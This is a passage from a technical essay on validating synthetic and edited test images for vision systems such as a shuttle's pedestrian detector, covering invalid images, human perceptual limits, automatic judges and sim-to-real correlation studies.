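Suppose 5% of the images in a test set are invalid and always count as failures, while the detector fails on 2% of the valid ones. Out of 10,000 images, the 500 invalid ones produce 500 recorded failures and the 9,500 valid ones produce 190. So 500 of the 690 failures, or 72%, are false. In general, if a share $v$ of the images is invalid and the system fails on a share $f$ of the valid ones, the false share of the failures is

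$$\frac{v}{v + (1-v)f}.$$

The measured failure rate is 6.9% instead of 2%, so a detector that meets a 95% threshold appears to miss it. The false share also grows as the detector improves. If it failed on 1% of valid images, 84% of the recorded failures would be false. With $f$ at 2%, the false share stays below 10% only if no more than about one image in 450 is invalid.

The tester could estimate $v$ from a sample and subtract it. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen images are invalid, the estimate is 5%, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 4.5%. Inspecting the 690 failures is more useful, and it takes far less work than inspecting all 10,000 images. Mixing in some images that the detector handled correctly keeps the inspectors from knowing which images are failures.

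Many generators search for failures, which makes the problem worse. A search keeps the images on which the system fails, so in this example 72% of the images it keeps would be invalid, although only 5% of the generated images are. The search also adjusts to its results, so if stronger edits cause more failures, it will use stronger edits, which are more likely to erase a pedestrian. It can even record failures for a perfect detector. With 50 independent edits of one scene, each with a 5% chance of being invalid, the chance of at least one recorded failure is 92%.

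### What people find when they look

Baresi and colleagues paid people to check the output of DILLEMA, their program that redraws a photograph from a rewritten caption. Five people judged each picture, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least four agreed. Of 300 randomly chosen pictures from the ImageNet test, only one had lost its label, so 99.7% kept theirs. The researchers also submitted 100 pictures that the classifier ResNet18 had got wrong, and the judges considered only 82.7% of those valid.

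One would expect a lower figure for pictures chosen because the system failed, but these two figures are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the edited pictures. If 17% of those were invalid, then about 9% of all the pictures were, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid ones instead of one. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The judges may have been stricter with the misclassified pictures, which they checked for interpretability as well as validity. The share of ResNet18's failures that were false is either close to zero or about one in six, depending on which figure is right.

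Baresi and colleagues use the less favourable figure to adjust the average error rate of three classifiers on the edited pictures from 47.0% to 38.9%. This is still far above their 3.1% error rate on the original pictures, so invalid pictures explain only a small part of the increase.

The results for driving are less reassuring. The researchers edited 100 images from SHIFT, a set of computer-rendered street scenes, and asked judges whether the roads, vehicles and pedestrians had survived. The judges found that 98.9% of the roads and all of the vehicles had survived, but only 84.6% of the pedestrians. The pedestrian figure is 11 out of 13, because only 15 images contained pedestrians and the judges could not agree on two of them. Its 95% interval runs from 58% to 96%. On the full set of edited images, a segmentation network's accuracy on pedestrians fell by 34 points. If 15% of the pedestrians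 had disappeared, that could account for up to 15 of those points.

A study of three search programs gives a clearer picture of what searching does. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, present HyNeA, which generates an image and then adjusts the generator in small steps until the tested system gives a wrong answer. A penalty on pixel changes keeps the result close to the first image. They compared it with two earlier programs, Mimicry and GIFTbench, and asked 20 people whether the original object was still present. This table combines their results with those for DILLEMA:

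| Images | Number judged | Selected for failure? | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baresi and colleagues, ImageNet, random | 300 | no | 99.7% |
| Baresi and colleagues, ImageNet, misclassified | 100 | yes | 82.7% |
| Baresi and colleagues, driving, pedestrians | 13 | no | 84.6% |
| Weissl and colleagues, HyNeA | 20 | yes | 78.7% |
| Weissl and colleagues, GIFTbench | 4 | yes | 46.3% |
| Weissl and colleagues, Mimicry | 20 | yes | 28.7% |

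HyNeA and GIFTbench both made the ImageNet classifiers fail every time, so comparing failures alone would rank them equal. But the raters left about a fifth of HyNeA's failures unconfirmed, compared with more than half of GIFTbench's. The raters were unsure about 2.5% of HyNeA's images and 7.5% of those from each of the other programs.

These percentages are based on very few images, and GIFTbench covered only pizzas and teddy bears. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Weissl and colleagues also tested HyNeA on driving scenes, where it made a detector lose confidence in selected objects, but they had no one check those images. Checks matter most here, because an edit can lower the detector's confidence in a car by removing the car. The penalty on pixel changes does little to protect distant pedestrians from removal,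 because they occupy few pixels.

These raters all judged the label, but people can also check whether an image shows what the tester asked for. For *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima needed pictures of invented animals with a specified shape, texture and pattern. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Image one picture with the desired shape and another with the desired texture and pattern. They checked all 1,600 results by hand and kept the 1,103 (69%) that had all three properties.

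If the three properties succeed or fail independently and equally often, each is right about 88% of the time. At that rate, an image meant to show five specified conditions would have all five right only 54% of the time. The rates for weather may differ from these rates for animal texture, but each added condition makes an error more likely. Discarding the bad images also leaves fewer examples of the combinations that the generator often gets wrong, which may be the ones the shuttle's tester most wanted.

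### How much alteration people tolerate

Having people check every image is slow. A tester can instead measure a human limit once, such as the 0.84 that Hu and colleagues measured for frost, and then keep test images within it.

This requires a scale that works for different alterations. The settings of the software won't do, because adding the same amount of brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture. Hu and colleagues use *visual information fidelity* (VIF), which compares how much information a viewer could extract from the altered picture with how much they could extract from the original. It relies on a statistical model of natural images and of human vision, and treats damage as local weakening of the signal plus random noise. They define visual change as

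$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF},$$

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. A value of 1 means that none of the original information is left.

They started with 50 alterations from two software libraries. They kept the 31 that matched a hazard on the CV-HAZOP list and could vary continuously, then picked eight that represented different hazards. For each of the eight, they made 1,000 altered pictures, and five people judged each picture. Participants saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a pattern of noise, and had to say whether the picture contained a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The main experiment produced 40,000 answers for altered pictures and 40,000 for the originals.

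Hu and colleagues derived two requirements from these answers. *Correctness-preservation* is the rule already described for frost, with the limit set where human accuracy drops significantly. *Prediction-preservation* concerns whether the system gives the same answer before and after the alteration, right or wrong, so it needs no labels. Its limit is the level at which people start to change their answers significantly more often than they do for barely altered pictures. These are the two limits for ImageNet pictures:

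| Alteration | Limit for correctness | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The large gap for contrast indicates that people began to change their answers long before their overall accuracy fell, which can happen if new mistakes and corrected ones roughly cancel out. The limits also aren't entirely settled, since Hu and colleagues give 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness in a worked example instead of 0.87. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, both limits for frost were 0.61, so a limit applies only to pictures like those in the experiment.

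Hu and colleagues then tested 13 classifiers, six on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some of the margins were tiny. ResNet50's accuracy at recognising cars, for example, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise, a loss of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with 95% confidence, its accuracy would have to rise by about 1.645 × 0.61, or one point. A classifier that was equally accurate on the original and noisy images would therefore fail, and one that starts at 99.5% can gain at most 0.5 points. The lack of passes reflects this strict test as well as weaknesses in the classifiers.

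The two requirements reveal different problems. Under JPEG compression, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers ranked second of seven for keeping its accuracy but last for keeping its answers unchanged. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed this instability.

#### The whole range of change

In a larger follow-up, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the single limit with a curve. They collected answers from 7,718 people for 14 alterations, again with a fifth of a second per picture but now with 16 categories to choose from. For each alteration, they plotted accuracy against $\Delta_v$ from 0 to 1. If $s_h$ is the human curve and $s_m$ that of a model, their main score is

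$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; s_h(v) - s_m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h(v)\,dv}.$$

The numerator includes only the parts of the range where people do better than the model, so a model that is never worse than people scores 1. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.52 for frost. After further training on about 12,000 pictures altered across the whole range, it scored 0.69.

The curves also show gaps in ImageNet-C, whose five severity levels covered only 33–59% of the range of visual change, depending on the corruption. Its Gaussian noise set included almost no pictures with a $\Delta_v$ below 0.5, so it barely tested mild noise. Two classifiers with nearly equal scores on the Gaussian noise pictures differed when Shen and colleagues tested the full range.

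None of the 21 models matched human accuracy across the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But the three best models were more accurate than people on images with heavy Gaussian noise, once $\Delta_v$ passed 0.85. Those images still contained enough information to identify the object, although people could no longer use it.

People also performed equally well across four mathematically different kinds of noise, and across five kinds of blur. Shen and colleagues suggest reusing human results within each group. A quick test of whether people can tell two alterations apart takes about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for a full experiment. The models did react differently, and they handled heavy uniform noise better than heavy Gaussian noise. A tester can therefore use the same human limit for different kinds of noise but still has to test the system on each one.

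### Whether people should set the limit

Vision systems in vehicles take over a task that people do, so it is reasonable to expect them to cope with any condition that doesn't trouble people. This human standard also gives testers a defensible limit on how much to degrade an image. Without some limit, a critic could always claim that the detector failed because the image was unreadable.

But a person who sees one picture for a fifth of a second doesn't represent a driver well. Hu and colleagues chose the short exposure to make the comparison with a network fairer. A driver gets many glances, and may have seen a pedestrian walk behind a parked van a moment earlier. The annotators of the ACDC dataset labeled more of each foggy image once they could consult the video and a clear view of the same place. With more time and context, people could probably read more heavily altered images, so limits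 based on brief glances may exclude test images that a driver could read.

The shuttle may also need to do better than people. Drivers hit pedestrians at night because they fail to see them, and a standard based on human sight would permit the same failures. The operator could instead base the standard on the shuttle's stopping distance. At 7 m/s, with one second to react and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the shuttle needs about 19 m to stop. It must detect everyone within that distance, whether or not a person could spot them in a brief glance. Missing someone 90 m away matters much less, even if most people could see them.

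The measure also has limits. VIF suits alterations that weaken the signal or add noise throughout an image, so Shen and colleagues exclude geometric changes from their method. It also handles occlusion poorly. A leaf on the windscreen that exactly covers a pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels changes 0.2% of a two-megapixel image, so the visual change would be close to 0 even though the pedestrian is completely hidden. Fog causes a similar problem, because $\Delta_v$ is one number for the whole image, and clear detail on nearby buildings can offset the loss of a distant pedestrian. The human limits are averages over many pictures, so a particular frosted picture may still be unreadable when its visual change is below 0.84.

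For fog added by formula, the tester can settle many cases by calculation. The pedestrian was in the original photograph, so the box still marks where they stood, and the only doubt is whether the foggy image contains any trace of them. In the earlier example, fog with 100 m visibility reduces the contrast between the coat and the wall to about one grey level at 97 m, when the program accounts for the camera's tone curve. Beyond that distance, rounding can remove the pedestrian from the file. It makes sense to report such pedestrians separately, since neither a person nor a detector could be expected to find them in that image.

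If the editor has removed someone from a generated image, that person's bounding box is wrong, however good the detector is.

### Filters that learn from people

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a company that inspects power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know whether its system would work in Canadian weather, so it added artificial snow. Some of the resulting images were unusable. In one, a white-out hid the equipment so thoroughly that even an expert could not have seen a fault. In another, the snowflakes were unrealistic.

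Ghobari and colleagues reject both images as invalid, but the images fail different checks. White-outs happen in Canada, so the first image may show its condition well and have lost only its label. It could still serve as a negative test case, like those in WildDash. The second image doesn't show real snow, even if the equipment is perfectly visible.

The program HiL-TV compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including VIF, PSNR and SSIM. A simple classifier learns from examples that people have already marked valid or invalid. The program keeps the classifier's result when its confidence meets a threshold set by the user, and sends a few of the remaining images to a person. It then retrains the classifier on the new answers and repeats the process until every image is marked valid or invalid. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but more manual work.

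HiL-TV's verdicts were 97.0% accurate on average on the power-line images and the dataset from Hu and colleagues. For the same amount of manual work, using all 13 measures gave an average accuracy 4.6% higher than VIF alone. Repeatedly asking a person added another 7.5%. Ghobari and colleagues explain that a fixed limit on one measure transfers poorly because typical values differ so much between datasets.

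The filter's average precision was 96.7%, but it can still accept too many invalid images. If that figure is the share of accepted images that are really valid, 3.3% are invalid. If a detector then fails on 2% of valid images and every invalid image counts as a failure, 63% of the recorded failures would come from invalid images. Most of the 13 measures also compare whole images, so the loss of one distant pedestrian would barely change them. One measure compares the two images' segmentation masks and might detect the loss, but only if the segmentation network can detect people in fog.

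### When the judge makes the same mistakes

That dependence affects every automatic judge. Vision-language models and CLIP can check thousands of images quickly, but they were trained on web images much like those used to train the generators, and some share components with them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. If the generator misrepresents dense fog, a judge built on CLIP may well accept the image.

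Suppose a generator erases a pedestrian in 400 of 10,000 images, and the judge never rejects a good image. If the judge overlooks 10% of the erasures, 40 bad images remain, and each counts as a false failure. A detector that fails on 2% of the other 9,600 images adds 192 real failures, so about 17% of the 232 failures are false. If the judge tends to mistake the generator's blurry, person-like shapes for pedestrians, it might overlook 60% of the erasures. Then 240 bad images remain, and 56% of the failures are false. The same judge could do very well in a trial on ordinary photographs, which don't contain such shapes.

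A judge that is too strict can also inflate the detector's measured performance. If the judge has trouble recognizing people in fog, it will reject images in which the pedestrian is faint but visible. Those are the images the detector is most likely to get wrong, so rejecting them makes the test set easier.

The risk is greatest when the system under test is also used to check the images. Weissl and colleagues checked that a starting image contained the intended object by testing whether the system recognised it. This is convenient, and it guarantees that any later failure is a change in the system's answer. But if a detector never detects people in dark coats, the check will reject every starting image in which the only person wears a dark coat, and the test will never reveal the weakness. The check can also accept an image with no person in it if the detector wrongly reports one.

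A judge's task is easier if it also receives the original image. The tester can crop each labeled box before and after the edit, show the two crops side by side, and ask whether the same person is still there. Cropping focuses the judge on the few pixels that matter, and it works for human inspectors too.

The tester can measure how often a judge overlooks lost pedestrians by removing some deliberately and counting how many removals the judge catches. Deliberate removals may be easier to spot than the generator's own mistakes, so mistakes that people have found in its output make a better test. The judge would have to catch all of 299 such mistakes to show with 95% confidence that it overlooks fewer than 1% of them. If 5% of the images are invalid, people would have to inspect about 6,000 images to find that many mistakes, far more than the 690 failures they could inspect directly.

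## Whether results on made images hold for real conditions

A detector that finds 90% of pedestrians in images with artificial fog may not find about 90% of them in real fog, even if the artificial fog has the right density and the bounding boxes are still correct. The shuttle's operator needs to know whether it will. On one view, the images don't have to look real, as long as they reduce the detector's performance as much as real weather does.

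*Worsening Perception* (Fursa, Fandi and colleagues, 2021) concerns a driverless racing car that steers between traffic cones. The car's path-planning software receives a list of cones, not the picture, so the researchers want made images to produce realistic detection errors and consider the images' appearance irrelevant. They sprayed water on the lens, filmed as the light faded, and labeled about 24,000 cones in 3,058 real images. The cone detector's average precision was 0.793 in good conditions, 0.587 with heavy droplets, 0.639 in the late afternoon, and 0.010 at night, 20 minutes later.

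The researchers then took good-weather images and either drew semi-transparent circles on them or dimmed them. Each effect has one setting that controls its strength, and they chose the value at which the detector scored the same as it did in the real condition.

Adjusting the strength of a simulated effect can almost always make a detector's score on made images match its score on real ones, because the score falls gradually as the effect gets stronger. Pasting larger and larger grey rectangles over the images would also produce a match, so a match alone doesn't show that the made images resemble real conditions. A better test would be to choose the setting with one detector and then check whether a different detector's scores also match at that setting.

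Filtered images can also match the average detection rate in real fog but produce different errors. Suppose that in real fog the shuttle's detector finds 95% of people within 20 m and 45% of those further away. If half of the people are within 20 m, it finds 70% overall. A tester could adjust a fog filter that ignores distance until the detector again finds 70% overall, but the detector might then find 70% of people at either distance. Because the shuttle needs about 19 m to stop, the test would then greatly exaggerate the danger.

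The timing of the errors also matters, especially for the planning software that Fursa and colleagues want to test. If a program draws new droplets for every frame and the detector misses a cone in 30% of frames, the chance that the detector misses that cone five times in a row is only $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. A real droplet stays in place and can hide the same cone in all five frames.

So Fursa and colleagues are right that a realistic look isn't the goal, but an equal average score is too weak a substitute. Artificial images can agree with real ones in four respects, which are roughly in order of strength:

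1. their appearance statistics, such as average contrast
2. the scores or ranking of several systems
3. the individual errors that a system makes on matched scenes
4. the parts of the image on which the system's answers depend

### Appearance statistics

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting programs on images with 23 kinds of artificial damage. To make the rain and snow more realistic, they looked for statistics that distinguish real bad-weather photographs from clear ones. They chose contrast and saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. At each of three severity levels, they required the artificial weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real weather on the relevant statistic.

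This check catches gross mistakes, such as added snow that leaves a picture as colourful as a summer photograph. But it is easy to pass, since a clear photograph with slightly reduced contrast and saturation might count as "rain" without any raindrops. The permitted range also leaves out the top and bottom tenth of real images, so it may exclude the heaviest weather, which a robustness criterion has to cover.

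The check applies only to rain and snow. Artificial haze, the closest equivalent to the shuttle's fog, raised the average counting error by 84%, the third-largest increase among the 23 kinds of damage. Hasan and Peng say their calibration doesn't show that programs would rank in the same order in real weather, and they call the benchmark a controlled stress test.

Asking a judge whether the weather looks right has a different weakness, since the judge may accept weather that is recognizable but not typical. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of vision-language models, which accepted 91.7% of real snow images and 93.3% of real rain images. The jury accepted 92.5% of the snow images made by two image editors, a slightly higher rate than for real snow. This is probably because real snowfall can be light enough to look like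 clear weather, while an editor may always paint obvious snow.

The same work also measured how far the edited images were from real bad-weather images in an embedding space. Some distance always remained, because the edited images were made from clear-day scenes whose content differed from that of the real bad-weather images. The distance therefore reflects both how realistic the weather looks and how much the streets differ.

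Nor does a poor match in appearance rule out similar scores, as Hashemi and colleagues found with driving images from the wrong night translator.

### Scores and rankings

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, directly compared scores on real and synthetic corruptions. They tested a range of segmentation networks, trained on the clear-weather Cityscapes images, on two sets. One was ACDC, which has real fog, night, rain and snow. The other was Cityscapes with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, all at severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

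For each pairing, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the networks' scores on the artificial and the real images. The correlation is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Squared |
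|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

ImageNet-C's artificial frost was a better guide than its artificial fog to which networks cope best with real fog. A corruption is named after the condition its programmer wanted to imitate, which may not be the real condition that affects networks in the same way. Neither corruption varies with distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The brightness corruption predicts little about performance at night, as one would expect, since it makes pictures brighter.

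Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog affect networks in moderately similar ways. Scores on the two could also correlate because strong networks tend to do well under any kind of damage, even when the conditions are unrelated. This could also explain part of the high correlation for snow. To show that artificial snow imitates snow in particular, scores on it would need to correlate more strongly with scores on real snow than with scores on real rain or night.

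Chance may also explain part of the gap between frost and fog. With 20 networks, for example, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about −0.11 to 0.69 for a correlation of 0.349 and from 0.34 to 0.86 for one of 0.680.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average of 0.759 that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. Their fog result contradicts this for anyone in the shuttle tester's position. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, reports the same pattern, with a strong correlation for snow and weak ones for fog and brightness. But it uses the same two sets of images at the same severity level and describes the analysis in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent evidence.

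#### A perfect correlation with the wrong scores

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle whether a detector meets a requirement. Suppose three detectors have these scores, and the pass mark is 85:

| Detector | Real fog | Artificial fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 85 |

The correlation is exactly 1 because every artificial score equals 55 plus half the real score. All three detectors pass on the artificial images, but none passes in real fog. The constant 55 and the factor of one half don't affect the correlation, but they do affect whether a detector meets the requirement $P(s) \ge \tau$.

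A tester who knew this line could raise the pass mark on artificial images to 97.5, which corresponds to 85 in real fog. But the tester needs real scores to find the line, and it may not hold for the next detector. Detector D, if trained on the same artificial fog, might score 98 on artificial images but 60 in real fog. Similar rankings on artificial and real images can help a tester choose between comparable detectors, as the translated night images did for Hashemi and colleagues, but the tester can't tell from them whether the chosen detector is good enough.

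It is unreasonable to expect scores on artificial and real images to match exactly, because scores also differ between real places. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compared a laboratory and a hallway, each in a real and a simulated version. A cone detector trained on simulated images performed similarly in the two simulated places but varied more between the two real ones. The difference between real places is therefore a useful benchmark for judging the gap between artificial and real images. The result also suggests that a simulator can make a detector look more consistent than it is.

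### Errors on matched scenes

A detector can score the same in real and artificial fog while making different errors. Suppose a shuttle's detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in real fog, and also misses 100 of the same 1,000 when a program adds fog to clear images of the same scenes. The detection rate is 90% in both cases, but if only 20 pedestrians are missed in both, the artificial fog doesn't show 80 of the 100 real misses. An engineer who used those images to find out which pedestrians cause trouble would mostly work on ones the detector already finds in real fog.

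To compare individual errors, researchers need the same scene as both a synthetic image and a real photograph. *3DB* (2021) introduced a program that renders objects under chosen conditions to find when a classifier fails. For each object, the researchers picked five rendered scenes that the classifier had got wrong and five that it had got right, then rebuilt them with physical objects and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both versions or wrong on both.

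*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a system that describes the inside of a car. The researchers recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, and three people who hadn't worked on the test program judged whether each pair showed the same situation. Because the system's answers vary, the researchers ran it three times on each image and took the majority answer for each feature. The agreement rate was

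$$\frac{\text{both correct} + \text{both wrong}}{\text{all features compared}} = 89\%.$$

The 89% agreement may be weaker evidence than the 85%, because more of it could be due to chance. In the *3DB* experiment, half of the rendered scenes were failures by design, so the real results would agree with the rendered ones 50% of the time even if the two were unrelated. If the in-car system was right about 90% of the features in both versions, unrelated errors would give an agreement of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%, and 89% would be only a modest improvement on chance. Likewise, the agreement rate for the 1,000 pedestrians is 84%, even though the two sets of errors have little in common.

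*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) compared real and simulated lidar recordings of identical scenarios. Object detectors still did best when the training and test data were both real or both simulated, so differences in traffic can't explain the whole gap between simulated and real results. At long range, simulated objects had more measurement points and less noise than real ones. Adding noise to make the simulation more realistic improved the detectors' performance, but removing some of the points for the same reason made it worse.

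Unless the scenes match, a tester can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the medium or the content. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, point out that two videos labeled "cut-in", in which a car pulls in front of another, can differ in speed, direction and timing. They started with generated videos of two dangerous events, a cut-in and a person crossing the road. They then rebuilt each event in the CARLA simulator, staged it on a closed test track, and checked that the same participants moved in the same way and order.

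Three systems that describe a driving scene and plan a path through it had an average overall score of 0.259 on the generated videos, 0.291 in the simulator and 0.325 on the test track. For the cut-in, however, the score was highest in the simulator. With only two events, these results are weak evidence about driving in general, but they show that a tester can't assume real images are always harder or always easier than artificial ones.

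### The same answer from different evidence

A detector can also get the same result in artificial and real fog by using different cues. The fog formula keeps the original photograph's shadows, so the shuttle's detector might find a distant pedestrian in artificial fog mainly by the shadow, and in real fog by the faint outline of the legs. If a parked car hid another pedestrian's legs, the detector would succeed only in the artificial fog.

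Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure such differences. They looked for the smallest, smoothest change to an image that shifts a system's output by a set amount. If $x$ is the original image and $x^*$ the changed one, their map of the evidence is

$$M(x) = \text{average of } |x^* - x| \text{ over the colour channels.}$$

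The map has high values where changing the pixels alters the answer. To compare a real image $x_r$ with an artificial one $x_s$, the researchers averaged each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculated

$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256} \big(M(x_r)_p - M(x_s)_p\big)^2.$$

They call this distance *decisive-feature fidelity*, although a lower value means a closer match.

#### A planted clue

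The researchers first checked that the measure can detect a difference they had created themselves. They added a small patch to the corner of road images and trained two copies of a system that predicts the steering angle. One copy was trained on images where the brightness of the patch indicated the correct angle and the road did not. For the other, the patch carried no useful information, so the copy had to rely on the road.

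On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch so that all three systems would give similar answers. Both copies agreed with the original system equally well, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the first copy's evidence map had 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would give, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's distance $D$ from the original system was also about twice the second's. Comparing outputs alone would not have revealed these differences. The researchers could not build an equivalent test for the other two systems in their study, which mark the drivable area and the lane lines.

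#### Real drives and generated copies

The main experiment used 96 pairs of images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. Ten versions of an image generator each produced an artificial counterpart of every real scene, and the researchers ran the three systems on the real and artificial images. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, the rank correlation between output agreement and $D$ would be strongly negative.

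| System | Correlation, main scenes | 95% interval | Correlation, scenes not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

All of the correlations are weak, and the one for steering on the main scenes has the wrong sign. In 14.8% of the 2,880 cases, the image and the output looked like a good match but the evidence differed a lot. That is close to the 13.5% expected if the apparent match and the difference in evidence were unrelated.

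Safaei and colleagues conclude that matching outputs don't show that a system uses the same evidence. The planted clue supports this for steering. The weak correlations are less convincing, because a noisy measure correlates weakly with everything. When the researchers calculated the evidence maps by a second method, the two sets of maps correlated well for the drivable area (0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The result for the drivable area is therefore the most trustworthy of the three.

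The outputs also seldom agreed closely, with average agreement of 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Three of the ten generators produced visibly poor images, but leaving them out didn't strengthen the expected relationship. It would be more informative to repeat the comparison with images good enough that the outputs nearly always match.

#### Which parts of the scene gain weight

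A distance doesn't show where the evidence has moved. In the companion paper *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) divided each scene into 19 classes, such as road, building and sky, and averaged the evidence map within each class. They compared 2,126 real KITTI images with their rendered clones. In the clones, the steering system depended more on terrain, walls and sky and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. Someone improving the simulator could start with those classes.

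These averages depend on how well the images in a pair line up, because if a car has moved slightly between them, the evidence moves too. They also depend on the search for the smallest change, which worked poorly for steering. In a sample of 50 rendered images, the median search ended 0.40 away from its target output, while the researchers considered 0.08 a reasonable limit. The steering results are therefore best used as suggestions about where to look.

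### The circularity problem

Every comparison above needs real images, or at least measurements from them. This leads to an objection to the whole approach:

1. Testers want artificial images of a condition because they lack real images of it.
2. Artificial images are good evidence about the condition only if a system behaves similarly on real images of it.
3. Finding out whether it does requires real, labeled images of that condition.
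4. So testers can check artificial images only where they don't need them, and can't check them where they do.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) describes a program that generates street scenes with chosen cars in chosen positions. Checking directly whether its results hold for real images would require photographs with exactly the same arrangements, plus labels for each car's position, direction, colour and type. The researchers instead cut cars out of real photographs and placed one in front of another to control how much of the car behind was hidden. The effects of occlusion in these composites and in the generated images had an average rank correlation of 0.91. Cutting and pasting can move a car sideways but can't turn it or change its colour, so the check covers only one of the properties that the program controls.

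The first premise is usually too strong, because testers often have some real images of a condition, but too few for a reliable result. The third premise is also open to question, because real images of a similar condition, or measurements of the fog, can provide part of the evidence.

#### A few real anchor points

Suppose the operator manages to photograph 100 pedestrians in real fog with 100 m visibility, and the tester adds the same fog by formula to clear images of the same scenes. The detector finds 84 people in both versions and misses 6 in both. It finds 8 only in the artificial fog and 2 only in the real fog. The artificial images therefore overstate the detection rate by 6 points, 92% against 86%. The 95% margin on this difference is

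$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{8 + 2 - (8-2)^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6 points either way.

If the detector then finds 91% of the pedestrians in 10,000 other images with the same artificial fog, the best estimate for real fog is 85%. The margin of error from the 10,000 images is about half a point, but the margin on the corrected figure is about 6 points because the correction is based on only 100 pairs. More artificial images would hardly reduce this margin. Artificial images can cover many more streets and pedestrians than the real ones, but the tester has to assume that the same correction applies to all of them.

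Using anchor points from milder conditions to correct results for harsher ones requires assuming that the error follows the same trend. If the artificial images overstate the rate by 1 percentage point at 300 m visibility and by 3 at 150 m, a straight line in fog density predicts 5 at 100 m. The true figure could be much larger if the detector's performance drops sharply between 150 m and 100 m. Separate anchor points for fog and for a low sun also don't validate images that combine them, because a low sun makes fog brighter in some directions than in others.

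#### Measuring the fog instead of the detector

A tester can also check whether the program gets the physics right. In fog with 100 m visibility, the contrast between a black board and a white board should fall to about 30% of its original value at 40 m and 9% at 80 m. If photographs of the boards in real fog match the program's output at both distances, the program probably handles contrast correctly. This check needs no pedestrians or labels, so one foggy morning or a session in a fog chamber may be enough.

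The measurement covers only what the boards can show, so it misses other changes on a real foggy day, when roads may be wet, drivers switch on their headlights, and people wear different clothes. It also doesn't show how much a small remaining error affects the detector. A difference of two grey levels may have no effect on detecting a nearby pedestrian but may determine whether the detector finds one who is barely visible.

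#### Photographing the same scene twice

Paired photographs help a tester learn more from a small number of real images. The operator could place mannequins at marked points on the shuttle's route and photograph them on a clear morning, then again in fog from the same place with the same camera. The tester then adds artificial fog of the measured density to the clear photographs and compares the detector's output for each mannequin in artificial and real fog. Because the content stays the same, any consistent difference comes from the artificial fog or from something else that the weather changed. ACDC's reference views are less suitable because the pedestrians differ between the two drives.

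Testing with mannequins wouldn't cover motion blur, because mannequins don't walk, and the operator still has to wait for fog. Feng and colleagues recommend physical tests mainly as confirmation after cheaper tests have narrowed down the cases. That saves effort, but if the tester takes only the cases that failed in artificial fog to the test track, nobody will discover the cases in which the detector succeeds in artificial fog and fails in real fog. Those mistakes are more dangerous, so the track tests should include some cases in which the detector succeeded in artificial fog.

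#### Claiming less

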